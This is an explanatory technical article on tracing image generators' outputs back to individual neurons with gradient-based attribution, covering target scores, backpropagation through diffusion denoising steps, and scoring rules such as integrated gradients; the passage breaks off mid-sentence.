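# Gradient-based attribution of an image generator's output to its neurons

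## What image generators compute and what it means for a neuron to contribute

An image generator is a neural network that turns random noise, usually together with a text prompt, into a picture. Along the way, it computes millions of intermediate numbers. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what these numbers represent. Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for tracing a property of the finished picture, such as the redness of a road sign, back to the internal parts that produced it. A researcher measures the property as a single number, called the target score, then uses calculus to work backward through the network and score each part's contribution.

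The parts that receive scores are mostly neurons. A neuron is a unit that combines numbers from earlier units into a single number, its activation. In image networks, a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of a grid, so each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. Most researchers count the whole channel as one neuron. Single weights, attention heads and entire layers can also receive scores, and the word "component" covers all of these, including neurons.

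Neuron-level attribution traces an image to the model's internal parts. Other methods trace it to what went into the model, such as the words of the prompt or the pictures in the training set. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), for example, attributes an image to its prompt with a heat map for each word.

### Two ways to make an image

The older of the two main designs is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator, which turns a random vector into an image, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. After training, the generator works alone and produces each image in one forward pass. The GAN that Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) takes 512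 random numbers as input and passes them through fifteen convolutional layers. The first layers have 512 channels on a 4×4 grid, and later groups of layers double the grid's width and height until it reaches 256×256 pixels.

An experimenter can treat the channels at any layer of such a generator as a complete description of the final picture. If the picture will contain a tree, the channels already encode it in some form. Bau, Zhu and colleagues point out in *GAN Dissection* (2018) that this leaves open how the channels encode the tree, and whether a few of them do so while the rest hardly matter. A tree neuron in a generator is part of the computation that draws the tree, whereas one in a classifier responds to a tree already in the input.

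A diffusion model makes its image gradually. During training, developers mix a clean picture $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture survives at noise level $t$. They show the network the mixture and train it to predict $\epsilon$, with the squared error as the loss. To generate, a sampler starts from pure noise, calls the network, removes part of the predicted noise, and calls the same network again on the slightly cleaner result. The number of these denoising steps runs from four in the fast model FLUX.1[schnell] to a thousand in some early systems. For attribution this is the main difference from a GAN: the same neuron acts again at every step, with a different activation each time.

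Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process out of pixel space, where much of the computation goes to detail that people barely perceive. They first trained an autoencoder, in which one network compresses a picture into a small grid (the latent) and another, the decoder, restores it. The diffusion model works only on latents, and the decoder turns the final one into pixels. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, used the source code of FLUX.1, a text-to-image model that Black Forest Labs released in 2024, to work out the corresponding sizes. A 512×512-pixel picture becomes a 64×64 grid with 16 channels, which has a twelfth as many numbers.

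The prompt enters through a separate text encoder, which converts words into vectors that the denoising network takes as extra input. On its own this steers the picture rather weakly, so many systems add classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training they blank out the condition (here, the prompt) at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with it and without it. At each denoising step the sampler runs both versions and combines them:

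$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z).$$

Here $z$ is the current noisy latent, $c$ the prompt and $w$ the guidance strength. A higher $w$ pushes the image toward the condition but reduces variety. Guidance runs the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, so every neuron has two activations. The output of the run without the prompt is subtracted, so a single neuron can push the image in opposite directions through the two runs. FLUX.1[dev], a slower variant of the schnell model, avoids the second run by taking the guidance strength as an input.

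Newer models also differ in what they predict. In Stable Diffusion 3, the network outputs a velocity, the direction of the straight line between noise and picture (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*). FLUX.1 does the same. Both models still generate an image in repeated steps.

### Inside the denoising network

Early latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion 1, use a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that first shrinks the grid and then enlarges it. Its neurons are channels, as in a GAN. Text enters through cross-attention. The network computes a query vector for each image position, and a key vector and a value vector for each prompt token (a word or piece of one). The match between query and key determines how much of the token's value reaches that position. Several attention heads do this in parallel,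 each with its own learned projections. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), text enters Stable Diffusion's U-Net at three resolutions.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into 2×2 patches and represents each patch as a token, a vector of 3,072 numbers in FLUX.1. A 512×512 picture gives 1,024 image tokens, each covering a square of 16×16 pixels. Every block of the transformer performs two operations on the tokens. Attention moves information between them, and a small network called an MLP transforms each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it, so this running vector, called the residual stream, is a sum of everything that earlier layers have put into it. This makes it easier to divide credit among those layers.

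FLUX.1 has a text stream and an image stream. As Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov describe in *DifFRACT* (2026), the two streams have separate weights in the first 19 blocks and exchange information there only through joint attention; the remaining 38 blocks process both together. A transformer's neurons are mainly in the hidden layers of its MLPs. By the sizing rule that Esser and colleagues used, a model with 24 blocks has 24 attention heads per block and 6,144 neurons in each MLP. With one MLP per stream in each block, it has nearly 300,000 neurons, each with its own activation at every token and denoising step.

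### Gradients and backpropagation

Testing so many neurons one at a time would mean generating the picture again for each. Gradients avoid that. The derivative of the target score $S$ with respect to an activation $a_i$ is the rate at which $S$ would change if something nudged $a_i$ slightly and the rest of the network responded as usual. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all neurons, and the chain rule supplies them:

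$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial a_i}.$$

The sum runs over the neurons $j$ in the next layer. A small change to neuron $i$ changes each neuron it feeds, which in turn affects the score, and these effects add up. Applied across the whole network, the rule multiplies the local effects along each path from the neuron to the score, then adds the products.

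Backpropagation applies the chain rule efficiently. A forward pass makes the image and stores the activations. A backward pass starts at the score and moves one layer at a time toward the noise, reusing derivatives already computed, so one pass gives the derivative for every neuron. Developers train networks with the same procedure, but they use the derivatives to adjust the weights, which stay fixed in attribution.

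The backward pass has to start from one number, but a 512×512 colour picture consists of 786,432. Tang and colleagues gave up on gradients for their word maps because they would have needed a backward pass through all the denoising steps for every pixel. A target score avoids this problem by reducing the property of interest to one number, such as the share of the picture that a separate recognition network labels as tree.

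### Active, sensitive, contributing

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is easy to mistake for two other things: whether the neuron is active at all, and how much of the picture is due to it. Suppose a generator has drawn a street with a red stop sign, and the target score is the redness of the sign. The network is invented, and simple enough to check by hand:

$$S = \min(A,\,1) - 0.5\,B + 0\cdot C.$$

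Neuron A applies red, and its effect levels off once A reaches 1. Neuron B applies white, and neuron C draws the clouds. In this picture, A is 2, B is 0 and C is 5, so the redness is 1.

| Neuron | Activation | Sensitivity: change in redness per unit of a small nudge | Contribution: redness lost when the neuron goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (red) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B (white) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C (clouds) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

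A different neuron ranks highest in each column. C is the most active and has no effect on the sign. B is inactive, but it is the only neuron for which a small change would alter the colour. A accounts for all of the redness, but its gradient is zero because at 2 it is already past the point where small changes affect the colour. This is called saturation, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the same function to show that a plain gradient can assign no contribution to an input that changed the output. Methods that turn gradients into contributions differ largely in how they handle saturation.

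Sensitivity and contribution can differ even without saturation. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) imagine a capital sum that equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar adds $10 to the total if it goes into the second investment, but only $1.05 if it goes into the first. Yet if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. The names for these two measures vary across the literature. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity local attribution and contribution global attribution, while *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls them sensitivity and saliency.

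Measuring a neuron's contribution also requires a baseline, a reference state that represents the neuron's absence. The table uses zero. If the baseline were instead A's average in this model's street scenes, and that average were 1.5, A would contribute nothing, because the sign would have been just as red. Both answers are valid because they compare the picture with different alternatives. Whatever the baseline, most methods require the contributions to add up to the difference between the actual score and the baseline score, as they do in the table. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses this requirement to distinguish attribution from a plain gradient.

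Real networks show the same gaps. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) removed filters from an image classifier and compared the damage with several importance scores. The correlation between activation and damage was only 0.07. They tested just ten top-ranked filters for each of 100 images, and such a narrow selection tends to weaken a correlation, but 0.07 is still close to zero. Part of the reason is that a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of neuron, never outputs a negative number, so its activation cannot show whether it pushes the classifier's score up or down.

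In a GAN for kitchen scenes, Bau and colleagues found a channel whose activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window. But large windows often appeared when the channel was inactive, presumably because other channels can produce them too. To measure contribution, they had to change the activations and observe the effect on the image. In a GAN for church scenes, they set the 20 most tree-specific of a layer's 512 channels to zero (ablation), which removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images.

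### What neuron-level answers are for

One use is finding the source of an error. For *GAN Dissection*, researchers looked at the images that most strongly activated each channel of one layer and marked 20 channels that appeared alongside visible defects, which took about ten minutes. Ablating those 20 channels lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random channels left it at 43.17. The test images were ones that strongly activated the faulty channels, so these scores measure the repair on bad images and overstate the improvement for the model as a whole. The researchers also searched by eye, which is impractical for 300,000 neurons.

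Researchers also look for the sources of a model's biases. For example, FLUX.1 tends to draw "a white stop sign" in red. Mazur and colleagues traced this mistake to internal signals on the words "stop sign" that favour red and often outweigh the requested white.

Intervening on neurons is also useful for editing images. Bau and colleagues built a painting program in which a brush stroke switches on 20 channels associated with, for example, domes, and the generator produces the pixels. They also used this kind of intervention to study what the model had learned. When they switched on 20 door channels over a building, a door appeared in a fitting size and style. Over a tree or in the sky, almost nothing happened, so later layers evidently suppress doors in implausible places. Because the same channels at the same strength can contribute a whole door in one spot and almost nothing in another,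 an attribution score describes a neuron's contribution to one particular picture, and a general statement about the neuron requires an average over many pictures.

A neuron may also be the wrong unit to score, since a single concept is often spread over many neurons. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that takes the activation vector $x$ at one point in the model, expands it into a much longer vector $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, and reconstructs the original as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $z$, which forces most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the activations when it is active. Researchers name a feature after the image regions or words that activate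 it most, and can then score it as they would a neuron. The reconstruction is never exact, so some of the model's activity belongs to no feature and goes unscored. A sparse autoencoder also describes only one location, so it doesn't show how an MLP turns earlier features into later ones. A related network, the transcoder, fills this gap by predicting an MLP's output from its input.

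## Choosing the number to differentiate and the denoising steps to go back through

An image classifier outputs one number per category, so a researcher who wants to know why it answered "church" can differentiate the number for "church". An image generator outputs pixel values, and no single pixel represents the church. The researcher therefore has to choose a number to differentiate and, in a diffusion model, decide how far back through the denoising steps to follow the gradient. These choices can greatly change a neuron's attribution score.

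### One backward pass instead of millions

Tang and colleagues objected that gradients require one backward pass per pixel, which is true for a heat map. At 512×512 pixels and the 30 steps they used, one picture would need nearly 8 million backward passes through the denoising network. They also tried changing the input slightly and comparing the results, but even minor changes produced a very different image. They ended up adding together attention scores, which the network computes anyway.

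Scoring neurons is much cheaper, because only the neurons need separate answers. Suppose the target score is a weighted sum of the pixel values $x_p$, with a weight $m_p$ of 1 inside some region and 0 outside it:

$$S = \sum_p m_p\,x_p, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i} = \sum_p m_p\,\frac{\partial x_p}{\partial a_i}.$$

The second sum contains a derivative for every pixel, but backpropagation doesn't compute them separately. It starts from the weights $m_p$ and carries the combined total back through the network, so one backward pass gives the result for every neuron, however many pixels the region has. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) relied on this in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* to score the individual weights of Stable Diffusion. They contrast their method with an earlier one that switches off random sets of components and fits a linear model to the results, which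 took 100,000 runs to explain a single prediction of an image classifier.

The sum loses information about location. Suppose a neuron shifts a white sign slightly to the right against a dark wall. The pixels at the right edge get brighter and those at the left edge get darker, so the total hardly changes and the neuron's derivative is close to zero, even though the neuron helps to place the sign. A researcher who cares about position can use several target scores, such as one for each half of the picture, but each score needs its own backward pass. This is practical for a dozen regions, but not for a full map of each neuron's effect on each pixel.

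### Scores computed from the finished picture

A sum of pixel values over a region measures brightness, or colour if red, green and blue have different weights. This works for asking why a sign is red but works badly for asking why there is a sign at all, because the region stays fixed while the gradient is computed. The derivative includes colour changes inside the sign's original outline but not any growth of the sign beyond it.

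The region may also contain things other than the object. The Python package *diffusers-interpret* uses gradients through Stable Diffusion to score how much each word of a prompt affects the whole picture or a rectangle within it. Its example prompt asks for a corgi with the Eiffel Tower in the background. When the user restricts the score to a rectangle of 330×255 pixels, the share of "Eiffel" falls from 17% to 5%, but the share of "background" rises from 15% to 23%, the same as "corgi". The package treats all pixels in the rectangle alike, so a pixel of grass behind the dog would count as much as a pixel of the dog. An outline from a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a kind of object, fits the object more closely, although shadows and reflections still tend to fall on the wrong side of it.

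A segmentation network can also supply the score itself, such as the share of tree in the picture, but the score shouldn't be computed by counting pixel labels. A small change to a neuron almost never flips a pixel from "sky" to "tree", so the derivative of the count is zero nearly everywhere. Adding up the network's tree probabilities over all pixels works because probabilities change smoothly. Every operation between the picture and the score has to be differentiable. For example, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) had to rewrite the JPEG compression algorithm before they could use compressibility as a score in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*.

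Their experiments give evidence about what different scores respond to. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise a chosen score by following its gradient back through the sampling process. Attribution computes such a gradient once, while training follows it for thousands of updates, so anything the score wrongly favours becomes visible in the pictures. In one experiment they prompted the model for a bear, a dog or a mouse and rewarded it for raising a standard classifier's confidence that the picture showed a cat. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures. If a researcher used this classifier's "cat" output as a target score, most of the credit would probably go to neurons that draw fur, and very little to neurons that draw a cat's shape.

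Classifiers can also change their answer because of pixel changes that, unlike texture, are too small for people to notice, so a neuron may get a high score for adding an imperceptible pattern. Repeating the attribution with a second classifier, built and trained differently, helps catch this. An object detector has the same weakness, but it can measure more than whether an object is present. Clark and colleagues used a detector's confidence and the area of its boxes to train an image generator to leave people out of pictures of a farmers' market.

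Another drawback of differentiating a probability is that pictures the classifier finds ambiguous count more than clear ones in an average. A two-class classifier usually computes an unbounded number, the logit, and converts it into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. The derivative of $p$ with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Within one picture, this factor shrinks every neuron's derivative equally, so the ranking stays the same. But in an average over many pictures, it gives a picture with $p = 0.5$ about 25 times the weight of one with $p = 0.99$, which differentiating the logit avoids.

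For properties that no classifier covers, researchers can use image-text similarity as the target score. A model such as CLIP turns a picture and a phrase into two vectors, and is trained to make those vectors similar when the picture and phrase match. This gives a score for almost any phrase, such as "a rusty stop sign". But the model compares the phrase with the whole picture, so the score may rise because of a country road in the background and not only because of the rust.

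Similarity scores also have their own biases. Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) and PickScore are both versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices between generated images. Clark and colleagues found that HPSv2 generally encourages more colourful but less photorealistic pictures. Training the generator on HPSv2 raised its average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.347. Training it on PickScore raised that score only to 0.288, less than a quarter of the improvement, even though both scores are supposed to measure what people like. An attribution that targets either score would therefore largely describe that particular scorer.

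### Scores that need no finished picture

The training loss of a diffusion model is already a single number. Nguyen and colleagues took a few real pictures of an object, added noise $\epsilon$, and used the negative of the squared prediction error as the target score:

$$S = -\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\rVert^2,$$

averaged over noise levels $t$. Here $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)$ is the network's prediction for the noisy picture $x_t$ and the prompt $c$. The score measures how well the network can restore existing pictures of the object, which is related to generating new ones but easier, since much of the object is still visible at low noise. It also covers the whole picture. If a stop sign fills 5% of the latent, it supplies 5% of the terms in the sum, and a neuron that helps to denoise skies and walls can outrank one that is specific to signs.

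For finding the weights behind a concept in order to erase it, Nguyen and colleagues passed over this loss, because earlier work on erasure had obtained worse results with it. They used the distance between two noise predictions instead:

$$S = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_b) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ names the concept and $c_b$ is a neutral prompt, such as an empty one. Denoising work that is the same with and without the concept drops out of this difference. What remains is the direction that classifier-free guidance amplifies. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), researchers multiplied the difference by ten and passed it through the decoder to see what it contained, which is a simple way to check such a target before using it.

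The distance measures everything that the word changes, which can include style, lighting and setting as well as the object. Because it is squared, it also doesn't record the direction of the change, so a large value shows that the word matters but not that it makes the object more recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues make another approximation by treating the neutral prediction as a constant when they compute the gradient. As a result, the gradient assigns a score even to weights that shift both predictions by the same amount and so leave the true distance unchanged.

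A third option is to differentiate the output of a small model that predicts the property from the network's internal activations. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li et al., 2025) trained linear classifiers to estimate properties such as a person's gender from activations in the middle of the U-Net at each denoising step. This needs very little backpropagation, but it measures only what a classifier can predict from the activations, and the later layers may use that information differently or not at all.

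All three scores use one run of the network at a time, so a researcher can compute them at any noise level without following the gradient from one denoising step to the next. Scores computed from the finished picture usually require following the gradient back through those steps.

### Backpropagating through the denoising chain

Let $x_T$ be the starting noise, $x_0$ the finished latent and $a_{i,t}$ the activation of neuron $i$ at step $t$, counting down to the last step, $t=1$. The activation directly affects the next latent, $x_{t-1}$, and the remaining steps pass the effect on:

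$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{i,t}} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\cdot\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_2}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{t-2}}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial a_{i,t}}.$$

The first factor includes the decoder if the score depends on pixels. The last factor covers the path from the neuron to the output of its own step. Each factor in between is a Jacobian, which holds the derivatives of every number in one latent with respect to every number in the previous latent. For a latent with 65,536 numbers, a Jacobian has over 4 billion entries, but backpropagation multiplies a vector by it without computing the full matrix.

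For models that predict a velocity $v$, such as FLUX.1, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, give each Jacobian as

$$\frac{\partial x_{s-1}}{\partial x_s} = I - h_s\,\frac{\partial v(x_s)}{\partial x_s},$$

where $h_s$ is the size of the step. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the part of a change that the sampler simply carries over to the next latent. The other term describes how the network reacts to the change. It may reinforce a faint red patch by drawing a sign there, or it may remove the patch as noise.

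The first obstacle is memory, because the backward pass needs the activations from every denoising step. In a diffusion transformer with 24 blocks, the image stream alone has about 150 million MLP activations per step for a 512×512 picture. Clark and colleagues reduced the memory needed with gradient checkpointing. During generation, they stored only the latent at the start of each step. During the backward pass, they reran the network one step at a time and discarded each step's activations after using them. This gives the same gradient but requires an extra forward pass per step. It let them backpropagate through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion.

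Checkpointing does not solve the second obstacle, which is that the product of the Jacobians can become very large or very small. Fifty Jacobians that each enlarged a change by 10% would multiply it by 117, and fifty that each shrank it by 10% would leave about half a percent of it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions both problems. In practice, Clark and colleagues saw gradients explode as they went back through more steps, while in *EasyTune* (2026), a study of models that generate motion, the product decayed rapidly toward zero.

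An exploding gradient makes training updates unstable, but in attribution it may be partly accurate, since a small change at the start of generation can lead to a different picture. However, a derivative describes only the effect of small changes, and a steep one is usually accurate over a shorter range. For example, a gradient may imply that removing a neuron would lower a probability by 40, which is impossible because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Exploding gradients also make scores from different steps hard to compare, since an early activation may rank above a late one mainly because there are more Jacobians between it and the picture.

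### Three ways to shorten the route

Truncation follows the gradient through only the last $K$ steps and treats everything before them as fixed. The Python package offers this to save memory, and its example uses the last 5 of 15 steps. For the earlier steps the result is exactly zero, as *Reward Score Matching* (2026) spells out for Clark and colleagues' method, and this is easy to misread as no effect. According to *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the early steps largely determine the layout of the picture. An attribution restricted to the last few steps therefore cannot identify the neurons that put the sign on the left, however large their effect was.

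Another way is to go back through every step but treat the input of each network call as a constant. In a velocity-predicting model with the usual sampler, the finished latent is the starting noise minus the sum of all the velocities, each multiplied by its step size. The gradient can go directly to each term of this sum, ignoring how a change at one step affects the network's output at later steps. This avoids multiplying a long chain of Jacobians, so the gradient doesn't explode. Wang and colleagues developed a similar method for training.

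The third way avoids the rest of the chain altogether. At any step, the noise prediction implies a guess at the clean picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

A researcher can decode this guess, compute the target score from it, and backpropagate through a single run of the network. But the guess is an average over all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy latent, so at high noise levels it is blurry, and a classifier trained on sharp photographs may respond to it unpredictably. Liang and colleagues add that it can contain leftover noise and artifacts.

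An invented sampler with a one-number latent shows how far these routes can diverge. The latent is the redness of a sign. There are two steps, each of size ½, and the same neuron acts in both. In the early step its activation is $a_2$. In the late step its activation $a_1$ equals the redness already there:

$$x_1 = x_2 + \tfrac12 a_2, \qquad a_1 = x_1, \qquad x_0 = x_1 + \tfrac12 a_1.$$

The target score is the final redness, $x_0$.

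| Route | Derivative for the early activation | Derivative for the late activation | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 0.75 | 0.5 | Effect on the finished picture, including the reactions of later steps |
| Last step only | 0 | 0.5 | Effect on the finished picture, given the latent that the last step received |
| All steps, inputs held constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | What each step itself adds to the finished picture |
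| Predicted clean image | 1 | 0.5 | Effect on the network's guess at that moment |

The four routes give the same value for the late step but four different values for the early one. Only the first accounts for the late step reinforcing red that is already in the image. If the late step removed red instead, with $a_1 = -x_1$, the full derivative for the early activation would fall to 0.25. The other numbers in the table would stay the same, even though the neuron's late activation would now counteract its early one.

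The third route leaves out a part (0.25 in the table) that corresponds to what Liang and colleagues call the nested gradient. They kept it in training at a reduced weight because, they argue, it captures how steps interact. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that its value for training varies by model. Their variant with one nested term beat their variant with none on all five quality measures for FLUX.1[dev], but on only two of five for FLUX.2-Klein, a newer model from the same developer.

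Both groups also tried computing the score on the real finished picture while sending the gradient back along a shortcut. Liang and colleagues' shortcut replaces the chain of denoising steps with two long jumps, so memory use stays constant and the gradient still reaches early steps. Its accuracy depends on how closely the jumps match the real path. Wang and colleagues observed that training with this method could collapse when the mismatch at the end of the path was very large.

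Most of the evidence on truncation comes from training, where shorter is often better. Clark and colleagues compared different values of $K$ by the preference score that the trained model reached, starting from 0.270:

| Steps that the gradient goes back through | Preference score after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 50 (all) | 0.303 |

Limiting the gradient's size helped the full version considerably but did not close the gap. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports a similar pattern for video with small numbers of steps. Going from one step to four raised the overall score from 53.2 to 55.4, with diminishing gains, while memory use grew from 56 to 75 gigabytes.

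The truncated gradient is better for training but not necessarily for attribution, which has to describe what the components did in a particular picture. Training only needs a direction that improves the model, and many directions will do. Clark and colleagues found that the one-step gradient was nearly perpendicular to longer gradients once those covered more than 30 steps. Their gradients were for added weights rather than neuron activations, but the result makes it risky to substitute a truncated gradient for the full one to save computation, since the two may have almost nothing in common.

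The choice of number and denoising steps should depend on what the researcher wants to explain. The last few steps may be enough for the texture of a sign's surface, but the gradient has to reach the early steps to explain the sign's position. In that case, a researcher can test whether the gradient's size is believable by ablating a few of the top-scoring neurons. The predicted clean image is the natural choice for finding out when a property first appears in the network's prediction and which neurons produce it.

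### One score per step

Unlike a weight, a neuron has a separate derivative for every run of the network. With 50 denoising steps and classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice per step, each neuron has 100 derivatives at every position in the picture.

Most studies reduce the per-step values to one number. Shi and colleagues add up the scores over all steps and sample pictures, and Nguyen and colleagues average their targets over noise levels. The sum of the full derivatives over all steps is the rate at which the target score would change if someone nudged the neuron by the same amount at every step. That suits Shi and colleagues, who later adjust the features they find in the same way at all steps.

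The sum over steps can mislead about what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron contributes 0.4 to the redness of a sign in the early steps, when the network lays out a red patch, and −0.4 in the late steps, when it tones the colour down. Its total is zero, the same as for a neuron that never affected the sign, even though switching it off in the early steps alone would cause a large change. The sum also gives the most weight to the steps with the largest gradients, which may be large because of the chain of Jacobians or because of the target. Shi and colleagues' target comes from classifiers that become more accurate as the picture gets cleaner, so the scores from the noisiest steps are the least trustworthy part of the total.

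All 50 scores can be kept, but they are hard to read. *I²AM* (Park and Jang, 2024) offers a workable compromise for attention maps in models that turn one image into another. Besides a single map summed over everything, it produces a separate map for each group of consecutive steps, which shows how the picture takes shape. Grouping gradient scores the same way requires no extra computation, because a backward pass through the full chain already computes the derivative at each step before they are summed.

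## Rules for turning gradients into a score for each neuron

A backward pass gives the derivative of the target score with respect to each neuron's activation at every denoising step. To turn this derivative into a contribution, a researcher multiplies it by a chosen change in activation. The researcher also chooses where to measure the derivative, because it may differ between the actual picture and the baseline. Most scoring rules differ only in these two choices, but layer-wise relevance propagation also changes the backward pass.

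### Multiplying the gradient by the activation

The plain gradient, $\partial S/\partial a_i$, needs one generation and one backward pass. Its main guarantee is implementation invariance, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires of all attribution methods. This means that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however their layers are arranged. But the gradient depends on the neuron's scale. If a developer halved a neuron's activation and doubled its outgoing weights, every picture would stay the same, but the gradient would double.

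Multiplying the gradient by the activation removes this dependence and gives an estimate of what ablation would do. A first-order Taylor expansion extends the score as a straight line from its current value, which predicts the score with neuron $i$ at zero:

$$S\big|_{a_i=0} \approx S - a_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}.$$

A neuron's estimated contribution, $C_i$, is its activation $a_i$ multiplied by the gradient with respect to $a_i$. If the baseline $a_i'$ is not zero, $a_i - a_i'$ replaces $a_i$ as the first factor. For a convolutional channel, researchers compute the product at each grid position and add up the results. One backward pass still gives the gradients for every neuron.

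The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly as the activation moves to the baseline. Saturation makes it too low, and a threshold can make it too high. Suppose a neuron adds brightness only when its activation exceeds 1, so that $S = \max(a-1,\,0)$, and its activation is 1.1. Removing the neuron lowers the score by 0.1, but the gradient times the activation is 1.1.

Even when the estimate is right for each neuron, the total can be wrong. Take an invented pixel whose brightness is clipped at 1:

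$$y = \min(1,\;h_1 + h_2), \qquad h_1 = h_2 = 1.$$

The sum is 2, well past the limit, so both gradients are zero and both neurons get a score of 0. That score is correct for removing either neuron alone, because the other keeps the pixel fully bright. But removing both turns the pixel black. The scores add up to 0 even though the two neurons together produce all of the pixel's brightness of 1.

A second pixel has the opposite problem. One neuron acts as a gate for the other:

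$$y = h_1 h_2, \qquad h_1 = 2,\; h_2 = 3.$$

The gradient for $h_1$ is 3, which gives a score of 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient for $h_2$ is 2, which also gives a score of 6. Again, each score is correct by itself, because setting either neuron to 0 lowers the pixel from 6 to 0. But the two scores add up to 12, which is twice the pixel's brightness.

Image generators contain many such products. In StyleGAN, a widely used family of GANs, a style vector sets a scale for each channel, and the picture depends on the channel multiplied by its scale. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 multiply their token vectors by scales computed from the noise level and a summary of the prompt. They also multiply the output of each attention layer and MLP by a gate before adding it to the residual stream. If a researcher scores both the channels and the scales, the same redness counts twice, and with three factors in a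 row it counts three times.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients fixes the totals. It measures the gradient at many points between the baseline and the actual state, and multiplies the average by the whole change in activation. For the activations $a$ of one layer and a baseline $a'$, the contribution of neuron $i$ is

$$C_i = (a_i - a_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(a' + \alpha(a-a')\big)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha.$$

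In return for the extra gradients, the method guarantees completeness:

$$\sum_i C_i = S(a) - S(a').$$

For the clipped pixel with a baseline of zero, both neurons rise from 0 to 1, and their sum reaches the limit halfway. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and each neuron gets 0.5. For the gated pixel, $h_1$'s gradient is the current value of $h_2$, which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so $h_1$ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for $h_2$ averages 1, so $h_2$ gets 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to 1 for the clipped pixel and 6 for the gated pixel, which match the pixels' values.

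These equal shares depend on the path. If the researcher raised $h_1$ to its full value first and $h_2$ afterward, $h_1$ would get nothing for the gated pixel, because the gate would still be closed, and $h_2$ would get all 6. Both paths satisfy completeness. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends the straight line on grounds of symmetry, because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. Economists derived the same formula for sharing the cost of a joint project.

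Another method averages the effect of switching on each neuron over every order in which the neurons could be switched on. It gives the two pixels the same shares as the straight path does, but the two methods can differ. If a score is the smaller of two activations, 1 and 3, the straight path gives all the credit to the neuron with the smaller activation, whereas averaging over orders gives each neuron half. The paper calls the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

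The path can also start at the network's input. Dhamdhere and colleagues defined conductance by moving the input from a baseline $x'$ to its actual value $x$ and measuring how much of the change in the score flows through each hidden neuron. Their formula adds up the flow from every input separately, which made it slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that it simplifies to

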